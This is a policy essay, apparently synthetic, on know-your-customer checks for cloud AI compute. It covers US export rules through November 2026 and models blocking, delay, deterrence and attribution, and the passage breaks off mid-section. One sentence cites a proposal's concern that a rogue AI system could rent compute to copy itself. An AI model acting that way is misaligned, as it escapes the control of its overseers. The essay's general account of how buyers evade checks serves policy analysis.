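# Blocking, delay, deterrence and attribution as purposes of know-your-customer checks on cloud computing

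## What know-your-customer checks by compute providers involve

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks require a business to identify its customers, verify what they say about themselves, screen them, watch for changes and keep records. Banks have had to do this for decades. Since 2021 the US government has tried to impose similar requirements on companies that rent out computing power, at first because foreign hackers were renting American servers and later because of artificial intelligence.

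Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, housed by the thousand in data centers. Most developers cannot afford these chips, so they rent computing power. A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, or a data center operator. Customers connect over the internet, run their work and pay by the hour. US cloud rules call this remote rental of servers, storage and networks infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

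Egan and Heim argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that chips are easier to control when customers rent them than when they own them. After a chip is exported, nobody can recall it or control how its owner uses it, and an owner can combine small batches into a large cluster. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider already meters its use for billing and can cut off the customer at any time. Partly for this reason, Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They thought a ban would make American companies lose market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. Cutting off a customer prevents future use of the provider's chips, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded.

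A cloud provider can measure how much an account uses without knowing who is behind the account. In 2023, US cloud providers were not required to find out who a customer was before giving them access to advanced AI compute.

### The steps of a scheme

Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote their paper to persuade the US government to create such an obligation. It is an early proposal that they expected to revise with the industry, but it is still useful because it describes the whole procedure step by step.

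The scheme sets a threshold because checking every cloud customer this closely would overwhelm providers with paperwork, much of it about people running websites. Egan and Heim would count the total arithmetic operations used by a customer's project. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached. Providers could do the count without looking at the customer's data, because they bill in chip-hours and can convert those into operations. A customer whose use was approaching the threshold would go through the checks before reaching it. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods get the same result from less compute.

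Above the threshold, the provider identifies the customer. For a company, this means collecting its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number, and a list of directors and senior managers. The provider also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The provider would collect each owner's full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document.

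Next the provider verifies these details against government registries at home and abroad. Egan and Heim expected little trouble with this, because companies keep the same documents ready for their banks. Ownership may be harder to verify than they expected. They pointed to a new US requirement that companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

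The customer also states in general terms what it wants the compute for, and the provider looks into anyone the customer will sublet it to. The stated purpose is hard to check because training a model and running one both take a great deal of compute, and because some providers sell "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. The provider can still see the type of cluster, how its chips are connected, and the hours of use.

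Screening compares the names with official lists. Egan and Heim cite the Treasury's list of people and companies under sanctions and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods. They also propose a "high-risk" profile, which takes more judgment to apply than a list. Its signs include owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than the most advanced models usually require.

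After giving a customer access, the provider watches for contracts that grow beyond the stated project and for usage that does not fit it, such as apparent training by a customer who said it would only run a finished model. Providers would exchange information to catch one customer acting as several, although US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. They would report to the government any customers who fit the high-risk profile, and keep records of the compute they supplied and the requests they turned down.

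Under Egan and Heim's KYC scheme, the provider and the government learn who the customer is, but the provider has to refuse the customer only if a separate rule forbids the sale. They suggested one such rule, a license requirement for supplying above-threshold compute to organizations on the Entity List, and did not propose a wider prohibition.

Most of the design comes from banking. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and the PATRIOT Act, US financial institutions must run a customer identification program, assess risks, examine riskier customers more closely, identify and verify beneficial owners, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim included all of these requirements in their design for compute providers. They also drew warnings from banking's history, including that banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators imposed penalties, and that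 customers split up transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

The comparison with banking holds well for identifying customers, which takes much the same paperwork whether a company wants a bank account or a cluster. It is weaker for monitoring, since a bank sees the amount and destination of each payment while a compute provider usually cannot see the work its chips are doing. It is weakest across borders, where compute providers have nothing comparable to the institutions that support checks by banks. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards for banks and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information. Banking's compliance costs probably overstate the burden on compute providers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion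 for financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, but banks check nearly all their customers, and this scheme would cover very few.

### US rules before November 2026

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not get a license to buy an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in a third country.

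Customer checks entered federal policy as a cybersecurity measure. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The aim was to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers and easier for investigators to trace them. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs. Drawing on a 2023 order by President Biden, the rule would also have required reports on foreign customers who train large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, but Commerce seems never to have issued a final rule, so the proposed requirements do not appear to be binding.

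KYC became a condition for certain chip exports in January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS previously presumed it would deny licenses to send advanced chips to China and Macau. It now reviews applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, if the applicant meets certain conditions. Among other conditions, the applicant must describe the KYC procedures the recipient will use to keep military users and other barred parties from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must also list every intended remote user that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A recipient that rents out the chips must not share the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up a trained model) with users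 not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

Under this arrangement, the recipient in China or Macau checks customers, not an American cloud provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security commits to routinely confirming the relevant certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. It is unclear how well the bureau can inspect the customer files of a data center in China.

### The rule of November 2026

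BIS narrowed the gap for rented chips with an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. An interim final rule binds at once, while the agency takes comments and may still revise it. Its stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop buyers from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

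The core of the rule is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It requires a license to export advanced chips and servers, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. The requirement applies if the party making the transaction has "knowledge" that the items are for a data center that will provide a significant volume of compute, and if that compute will go to or serve companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The D:5 countries are those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

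"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to its specifications, so its TPP is about 15,832. The threshold equals about 758 H200s (about 95 standard eight-chip servers) or about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

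Egan and Heim's proposed threshold would add up the operations a customer uses over time, whereas the BIS threshold counts the capacity a data center provides, however long the customer keeps it. The BIS threshold is also fairly low, so a customer could cross it with a cluster much smaller than a leading developer would want. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 758 H200s a little over two years, running without pause at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed.

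Data centers that share resources and balance work between them as one system are "linked", and their capacity is counted together, so operators cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how capacity is added up.

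The "knowledge" standard turns § 744.24 into a duty to check customers. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS also states that data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters must conduct "robust due diligence" on the companies they serve. They have to find out whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls such a company, even through intermediaries. Under the scheme above, that means identifying the customer, tracing its owners and verifying both. The duty continues after the sale. If a data center that bought its chips for a permitted use later starts to provide compute above the threshold to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes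 the transfer needs a license.

Data centers that already served such customers before the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from its effective date, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data-center deployments for D:5 and Macau companies, which Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable.

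In addition to § 744.24, exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

The rule still works by controlling the movement of chips. It does not make renting them an export, so Wiley read it as narrowing the old position on cloud services rather than fully reversing it. This limit matters most inside the United States. Section 744.24 refers to data centers "wherever located", but exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as the regulations define them, all involve goods that are leaving the country or are already abroad. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside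 the rule.

### Duties in force and duties still proposed

As of early December 2026, the binding duties cover only certain chips and certain customers. Section 744.24, including its due diligence provisions, applies to those who supply or operate advanced chips in foreign data centers. The KYC conditions of January 2026 apply to exporters who want case-by-case review for China or Macau. Sanctions law also forbids American companies from providing services, including cloud services, to anyone on the Treasury's blocked list. No US rule in force appears to require compute providers to identify every customer, or even every large one.

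A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would extend export controls to remote access itself. Foreign entities would need a BIS license to access controlled items through a cloud or similar network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). This would provide direct authority over rentals, which § 744.24 covers only through the chips. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the *Remote Access Security Act* page on the bill tracker The Lobby lists Senate passage as pending. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Tim Scott, has backed a slate of chip-export bills that committee members want in the year-end defense package. The report does not name the bills, so it is unclear whether the Remote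 Access Security Act is among them.

The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, whereas Egan and Heim proposed making it mandatory.

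## Four purposes of customer checks and how to tell them apart

Governments give several reasons for making compute providers check their customers, often in the same sentence. Most of those reasons fall under four purposes: blocking, delay, deterrence and attribution. A scheme can serve one purpose badly and another well. For example, a check that lets in nearly every determined buyer may still leave records that identify those buyers later.

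### The four definitions

Blocking means preventing a restricted buyer from getting the compute at all. A restricted buyer is a person or organization that a rule bars from buying the compute or allows to buy it only under certain conditions. The measure of success is the share of restricted buyers who never get the compute from anyone. A provider's count of refusals is a poor substitute, because a buyer who is refused nine times and accepted on the tenth try adds nine refusals to the count but still gets the compute.

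Delay is the time a restricted buyer loses because of the check, even if it eventually gets the compute. The money it spends getting past the check also counts, since lost time and added expense both make access harder without ruling it out. The check succeeds if the buyer loses more months and dollars than it would have without one, and if the lost time matters to that buyer. Losing three months hurts a company racing competitors to release a model but hardly affects a laboratory with no deadline. The wait and expense for honest customers count against the scheme.

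Deterrence works when fear of later punishment stops a restricted buyer from trying to get compute, or stops a provider from serving one. Success is hard to observe because it leaves no attempt or sale to record. If no suspicious customers apply, they may be afraid, but they may also have gone to a provider with weaker checks (displacement) or never have wanted the compute. Evidence has to come from comparisons, such as how buyers and providers behaved before and after a large fine.

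Attribution means establishing after the fact which person, organization or state used an account. It succeeds when investigators can name the real user with evidence strong enough for what they plan to do next. A criminal conviction requires stronger evidence than closing an account. Attribution does not by itself stop the use being investigated.

| Purpose | When it acts | On whom | Main steps of the scheme |
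|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Before use | Restricted buyers | Verification and screening, backed by a rule against the sale |
| Delay | Before use, and again whenever a buyer has to start over | Restricted buyers, and honest customers as a side effect | Identification, verification and questions about purpose |
| Deterrence | Before an application or a sale, through the prospect of punishment afterward | Buyers and providers | Record-keeping and reporting, backed by penalties |
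| Attribution | During use, when the provider collects records, and afterward, when investigators read them | The user behind the account | Identification, monitoring and record-keeping |

One event can serve two purposes. A provider that turns away a suspicious customer because it fears a fine has been deterred, and it has also blocked the customer, at least for the moment.

Governments also want early warning of what AI developers are doing, which is separate from the four purposes. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) summarized, included reports on large AI training that would have served this purpose. Such a report can concern a customer who gave a true name and broke no rule. A report serves its purpose if officials learn of a worrying model early enough to respond, even if the provider refuses nobody and investigators have nobody to trace.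 Blocking begins only if officials use the warning to ban a customer.

### Expected failure and expected punishment

Deterrence can work by punishment or by denial, a distinction the American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew around 1960 in writing about nuclear strategy. As Rushby (2025) recounts in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, Snyder reasoned that a state can deter an opponent by threatening a penalty, which he called deterrence by punishment, or by "having the capability to deny the other party any gains", which he called deterrence by denial. A buyer is deterred by denial if it stays away from a cloud provider because it expects to be refused, and by the threat of punishment if it thinks it could get access but fears prosecution.

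Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defense, which works on its capability, according to Yamashita in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Blocking is the counterpart of defense, because a refusal keeps a buyer out whatever the buyer believed beforehand. Deterrence depends entirely on belief, so an accurate check deters nobody if nobody has heard of it, though it can still block, and a weak check with a strong reputation may deter for as long as the reputation lasts. Paul Davis's later definition, which Rushby quotes, makes the role of belief explicit by requiring that the adversary "see a credible capability" to prevent gains large enough to motivate the action. On that definition, a check can deter without taking away everything a buyer hopes for, as long as what remains no longer seems worth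 the trouble.

In Yamashita's comparison, based on Snyder, punishment tends to be less likely than denial but more damaging, and the opponent finds the damage harder to estimate. This comparison carries over to compute better than the reasons behind it do. A nuclear state may hesitate to retaliate because it would be hit in return, whereas investigators of a cloud account may be unable to identify the buyer or may find that it is in a country that will not cooperate.

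Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, point out two practical advantages of denial over punishment. A state can demonstrate its defenses more easily than its willingness to punish, and the defenses remain useful if deterrence fails. The second advantage applies directly to customer checks. A buyer who is not deterred by verification still has to get through it, whereas a buyer who is not deterred by the prospect of a fine may have trained and downloaded its model before any fine arrives. The first advantage applies less well, because a provider that shows exactly how its checks work also helps people evade them. Among the works that Rushby reviews, the closest to the case of compute is by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan on cyberspace, where attackers also hide their identities. Borghard and Lonergan thought deterrence was possible in cyberspace, but that frameworks built on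 punishment suited it badly.

Snyder accepted that no "absolutely sharp distinction" separates denial from punishment. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* attributes part of the overlap to costs, which theorists usually associate with punishment but which arguably matter in denial too. Customer checks often deter buyers through such costs. For example, a buyer may give up because five attempts would be too slow and too expensive, even though they don't expect to fail or be punished.

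When judging a scheme, it makes sense to use the word "deterrence" only when people decide not to try because they fear punishment. If they decide not to try because it would be too expensive or slow, that counts as cost and delay, and if they expect to be refused, it counts as blocking. Governments would strengthen these effects in different ways. Better verification makes refusal more likely and attempts more expensive, while increasing the fear of punishment requires investigators, prosecutors and help from other countries.

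### The purposes stated in US documents

The preamble to Trump's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) begins with a problem of attribution. Foreign hackers rent American servers for their attacks, then move to other servers and destroy the evidence before officials can get information through legal process. Foreign resellers make it easier for them to escape notice. Trump wanted providers to verify customers' identities and keep records, both to deter these hackers from using American infrastructure and to help investigate their transactions. The records would include a customer's name, address, national identification number, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, along with the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account and the dates and times.

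None of this requires a provider to refuse anyone. A foreign hacker who gave a true name could still open an account. The preamble mentions blocking separately, citing the need to "limit certain foreign actors' access" in appropriate circumstances. To do this, the order allows the Secretary of Commerce to impose "special measures" that prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them. These can apply to a particular foreign person or to everyone in a foreign jurisdiction with a record of such abuse, which would shut out many people who had done nothing wrong. Before choosing a measure, the secretary must consider the burden on American providers and the effect on legitimate business.

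The special measures could not take effect until 180 days after Commerce issued final rules on verifying identity. Commerce seems never to have issued those rules, so the blocking part of the order has apparently gone unused.

These documents use the word "deter" broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes the special measures in its summary as meant "to deter" hackers' use of American services, but a power to prohibit an account is denial in Snyder's terms. Delay is not among the order's stated aims, although a hacker who had to pass an identity check at every move would presumably lose time.

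Blocking is the main purpose of the 2026 rules. In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the KYC procedures are meant "to screen and prevent unauthorized remote access". Exporters must also submit a list of remote users, which lets the government see who those users are before it decides on a license. The Bureau says the November rule is also meant to prevent circumvention, and the rule's warning to data centers that continue without a license adds a threat of punishment for providers.

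Egan and Heim's abstract lists early warning as the first benefit, meaning the chance to identify sudden or troubling advances in AI capability. It then lists building the government's capacity to regulate and making export controls more precise. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to be able to make providers deny access to "entities of concern". A footnote adds that providers should confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system could not rent compute to copy itself.

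Egan and Heim say little about attribution in their proposal. Providers would keep records partly "to aid in investigations" and partly to demonstrate their own compliance. On deterrence, Egan and Heim recommend penalties for providers that deliberately ignore the scheme and suggest paying employees who report violations, but they do not propose new penalties for customers. They mention slowing China down only as an expected effect of the 2022 controls on chip exports, and do not list it among the benefits of KYC.

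### What a restricted buyer stands to gain

A simple model shows how the purposes combine from the buyer's side. Suppose a restricted buyer gains V from the compute. Each attempt to get it costs c and takes t months, and each month of delay costs L. A check refuses each attempt with probability d, and the buyer keeps trying until it succeeds. The buyer is later punished with probability q, at a cost of F.

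An attempt succeeds with probability 1 − d, so the buyer needs 1/(1 − d) attempts on average. Each attempt costs c in money and Lt in lost time. The expected payoff is therefore

V − (c + Lt)/(1 − d) − qF

This example uses V = 10, c = 0.1, L = 0.5, t = 1 and F = 20, with all money in millions of dollars. These values are illustrative, not measured. The table gives the payoff for several values of d and q.

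| Chance of refusal (d) | Chance of punishment (q) | Average attempts | Cost of attempts and lost time | Expected punishment | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 0 | −2 |

In the first row, the check refuses four attempts in five, but every buyer who persists gets in, so the scheme fails completely at blocking. On average, the buyer still spends $0.5 million on attempts, loses $2.5 million by waiting five months, and faces an expected punishment of $4 million. Together these take away 70 percent of what the buyer hoped to gain. Waiting times vary widely, with one buyer in five getting in at the first attempt and about a third still trying after five months.

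Doubling the chance of punishment, q, as in the second row, makes the payoff negative, so the buyer stays away. The payoff is zero at q = 0.35. Attribution matters because investigators cannot punish a buyer they have not identified. If they identify half of all buyers and can punish 40 percent of those, q is 0.2. Records good enough to identify every buyer would raise q to 0.4, even if the penalty and the government's reach abroad stayed the same. If no court can reach the buyer, q stays close to zero even with better records.

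Even with no threat of punishment (q = 0), a check can keep a buyer away, but only if it refuses more than 94 percent of attempts. The same increase in the refusal rate costs the buyer more when the rate is already high. An increase from zero to 10 percent costs about $70,000, while one from 80 to 90 percent costs $3 million.

Blocking never happens in this model because the buyer can try without limit. A real buyer may have a deadline, or may run out of providers if providers tell each other which customers they have refused. At the same 80 percent refusal rate, a buyer with only three attempts would fail about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Blocking therefore depends as much on how many attempts a buyer has as on the accuracy of each check.

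The political scientist Alexander George devised an older formula of this kind for war, which Yamashita reproduces. Under this formula, deterrence is likely to succeed if the aggressor believes that p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage it expects and B its benefit from attacking. George assumes that the aggressor gets the benefit only if there is no retaliation. A compute buyer who is caught a year later has probably kept its trained model, so the buyer's formula weighs the punishment against the whole of V, which makes deterrence harder. With a benefit of 10 and a total penalty of 20, ignoring the cost of attempts, George's aggressor is deterred when the chance of retaliation exceeds one in three, while the compute buyer is deterred only when the chance of punishment exceeds one in two.

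The model assumes that the buyer knows all the numbers and cares only about the average result, whereas a cautious company might avoid a gamble that a state-backed laboratory would take. It keeps the chance of refusal fixed, although providers may learn to recognize a returning buyer and buyers may learn from a refusal. It also keeps the chance of punishment fixed, although every failed application can leave another record. It treats each month of delay as equally harmful, so it doesn't cover a buyer whose project becomes worthless after a certain date. Finally, it counts all the time and money spent on an attempt as an effect of the check, although honest customers also spend some time and money arranging a large contract.

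The model's most important omission is probably displacement. In the model, a buyer who stays away gets nothing. If a foreign provider offers slower chips that are worth $4 million after all costs to the buyer in the first row, that buyer will go there, since $4 million is more than $3 million. The American provider sees no application and may conclude that the scheme has deterred someone.

### Hard cases

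Suppose a provider finds out after three months that its customer is a front for a restricted buyer, and closes the account. Blocking has failed, because the buyer has had three months of compute. How much that failure matters depends on what the buyer finished. In that time, a cluster of 758 H200 chips, roughly the size at which the November rule begins to apply, could perform about 12 percent of GPT-4's estimated training operations, which is enough to train a smaller model. If the buyer needed six months, it may have saved a copy of the half-trained model and be able to resume elsewhere. Closing the account then delays the buyer by the time it takes to find another provider. The special measures in Trump's order cover both "opening or maintaining" an account, so what the order means by limiting access is broader than blocking.

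The same closure could count as blocking under a rule with a threshold. In the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, providers would set alerts at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. If the rule restricts only compute above the threshold, a buyer cut off at that point has not yet received any restricted compute.

A buyer who settles for fewer chips is harder to classify. Suppose a Chinese company wants 3,000 H200s in a foreign data center and takes 700. Those 700 chips come to about 11,100,000 TPP, which is under the November rule's limit of 12,000,000 if the data center, together with any others linked to it, serves no other customers from the listed countries. The company has not evaded the rule. If the provider refused the larger order, the rule blocked the company from the larger cluster but not from all compute. If the provider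 would have sold it 3,000 chips but held back for fear of penalties, the rule deterred the provider. Either way, the company is delayed, because a job that takes three months on 3,000 chips takes nearly 13 months on 700, assuming it runs equally well on the smaller cluster.

Egan and Heim expected few customers to come near their threshold without crossing it, because leading AI developers use far more compute than everyone else. The November limit is low enough that a mid-sized developer might well stay just below it.

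In the last case, a buyer opens an account under a false name, passes verification and trains a model. A year later, investigators follow the payment and login records to a real engineer. The identity check failed to block the buyer, but attribution may still succeed. The records listed in Trump's order include payment details and login times as well as names, and these can help investigators even when the name is false.

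If the engineer ran the training and investigators can show who employed her, they have identified the user. If she only sold her identity documents and never touched the account, they still do not know who used the compute. Even a correct identification comes too late to deter this buyer, which made its decision a year earlier. It may deter later buyers if they hear about it and some punishment follows.

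## Blocking access

A rule blocks a restricted buyer only if every provider that could serve the buyer turns it away and the buyer has no good substitute, such as chips from a maker outside the rule. The rule must therefore bind nearly every provider with enough suitable chips, and those providers must rarely accept a restricted buyer by mistake. Failing one of these conditions can undo success on the others. If American companies check their customers perfectly but a foreign company outside the rule rents out the same chips, a restricted buyer can still get them.

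### The weakest provider

Suppose ten providers have suitable chips, and each one's check leads it to refuse a particular restricted buyer with probability 0.9. If the providers decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, which leaves the buyer about a 65 percent chance that at least one accepts. To reduce that chance to 10 percent, each provider would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.99.

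If the providers share refusals perfectly, one refusal counts for all ten, so the buyer gets only one attempt and its chance of success falls to 10 percent. In actual markets, the chance probably lies between the two figures. Providers that consult the same company registries will tend to catch and miss the same false papers, so their decisions are not independent. Sharing is also imperfect, because a provider may not recognize a buyer that returns under another name.

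Providers also differ in how careful they are. The chance that all of them refuse is the product of their separate refusal rates, so a small improvement raises it most at the provider with the lowest rate. The table shows the size of this effect. Its last column assumes that providers share refusals and that the buyer knows which provider is weakest and goes there first.

| Ten providers and their refusal rates | Chance that at least one accepts, without sharing | Chance of acceptance with perfect sharing |
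|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 65% | 10% |
| All at 0.99 | 10% | 1% |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 54% | 50% |
| Nine at 0.999, one at 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.9 | 18% | 10% |
| Nine at 0.999, one at 0 | 100% | 100% |

With nine careful providers and one careless one, the buyer's chance of getting access is 54 percent. Cutting the careful providers' mistakes by a factor of ten lowers it to 50 percent, but raising the careless provider's chance of refusing the buyer to 90 percent lowers it to 18 percent. Sharing refusals hardly helps against a careless provider, because a buyer that applies there first has no earlier refusal on record. A government that wants to block buyers should therefore worry more about the minimum standard, and any company it doesn't cover, than about its best companies.

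The calculation leaves out providers' capacity. A careless provider can serve only as many restricted buyers as it has chips for, so it may let one developer get around the block without adding much to a whole country's supply.

### NSTAC's case against identity checks

Official doubts about blocking go back at least to 2023. In December 2022 the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives that advises the US president, how companies could reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. The working draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* concluded that the identity checks on foreign customers that Trump had ordered in 2021 would be "unlikely to decrease" the abuse. The committee approved its recommendations in late September 2023, according to Blumenfeld's *NSTAC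 report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* (2023).

NSTAC concluded that keeping foreign actors off American infrastructure was infeasible, mostly for reasons given by experts who briefed it. The hackers who most concern US investigators, such as those working for foreign states, are also the most likely to pass as Americans, and a check on foreigners alone gives them another reason to do so. Some would break into other people's systems instead of applying for an account. Others would want stolen identities, and the market for those would grow. In many cases the abuser buys from a foreign reseller and has no direct dealings with the American provider, and the planned rules did not clearly address resellers. Hackers could also move to uncooperative providers abroad. NSTAC also concluded that companies should get more help to detect and disrupt abuse.

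The point about moving abroad does not fit the finding well, because if hackers left for foreign providers, abuse of American servers would fall even if hacking did not. It is still a good argument about hacking as a whole, and that is the argument that matters for AI compute, since a government that wants to keep a developer from training a model gains little if the developer trains it in another country.

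NSTAC admitted that it had little evidence. Nobody briefed it on any rigorous study of the tradeoffs in trying to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones. It found the scale of the abuse poorly documented and could not get data for a comparison with banks. One government official told the committee they had no data on whether an identity requirement would be useful, while others expected it to make threats easier to monitor. The committee's members came from the kinds of companies that would have to carry out the checks. The finding is the opinion of people who know the systems well, but nobody had measured the effect.

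### Whether large clusters are different

Supporters of compute checks can reply that NSTAC was looking at a different kind of customer. Hackers mostly need small, cheap servers to disguise where their traffic comes from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes how hackers set up accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. A developer who wants to train a large model needs hundreds or thousands of chips, often for months. Renting 758 H200s, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 rule, would cost about $1.6 million a month at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour. Few customers place orders that large, and those who do normally negotiate a contract first, so the provider has time to find out who they are.

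This reply answers the objection about speed well, because a provider negotiating a contract worth millions has time to check the customer. NSTAC thought that nobody could separate foreign from domestic abusers "with speed and accuracy", especially in routine online business. The reply also deals with most hijacked accounts, because the real account holder would soon notice such a large bill, and the provider would notice that the chips were in use.

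The reply is weaker on false identity. A large contract justifies closer checks on a customer's owners and source of money, but it also justifies more effort by the buyer to pass them. A developer about to spend $20 million might set up a company with real directors, real premises and a plausible business, which a hacker renting a $20 server would be unlikely to do. The provider also has more to lose by refusing an order that would fill a large part of its data center.

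Resellers of any size remain a problem. NSTAC noted that they account for a tiny share of cloud sales, and foreign resellers for even less, but a single intermediary in AI compute can be very large. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, US authorities have been investigating one such intermediary, the Singapore company Megaspeed, over the supply of American AI compute to Chinese customers.

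The reply does not resolve the problem of displacement abroad. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access through overseas data centers could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These forecasts show that foreign providers had the chips, or expected to get them, and were willing to rent them out. They are not evidence that customer checks failed, because both came out before the November rule, when a Chinese company could often rent under its own name.

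The reply also applies better to training a model than to running a finished one. Training a large model uses many chips linked by fast connections, which makes the customer conspicuous. The work of answering users' questions with a finished model divides easily into small jobs that a company can spread over many ordinary accounts, so NSTAC's doubts apply almost unchanged to that use.

### The Chinese domain-name experiment

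Nobody has published a comparable test of identity checks on compute, but China ran something close to one for internet domain names. Spammers need a steady supply of domain names, the addresses of the websites they advertise, because spam filters soon block each one. For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could register a name ending in .cn with few documents for one yuan, then about 10 to 15 US cents. Spammers bought these names in bulk and discarded them after brief use.

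The registry that runs .cn, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), changed its rules on December 14, 2009, with three days' notice. It began requiring and validating paper documents, and restricted registrations by individuals and by customers of non-Chinese registrars (the companies that sell domain names). The lowest price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10. In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues measured how spammers responded. They looked up the registration dates of 1,000 randomly chosen domain names from spam, and tracked the names that appeared in three spam email feeds and on a widely used blacklist from November 2009 to March 2010.

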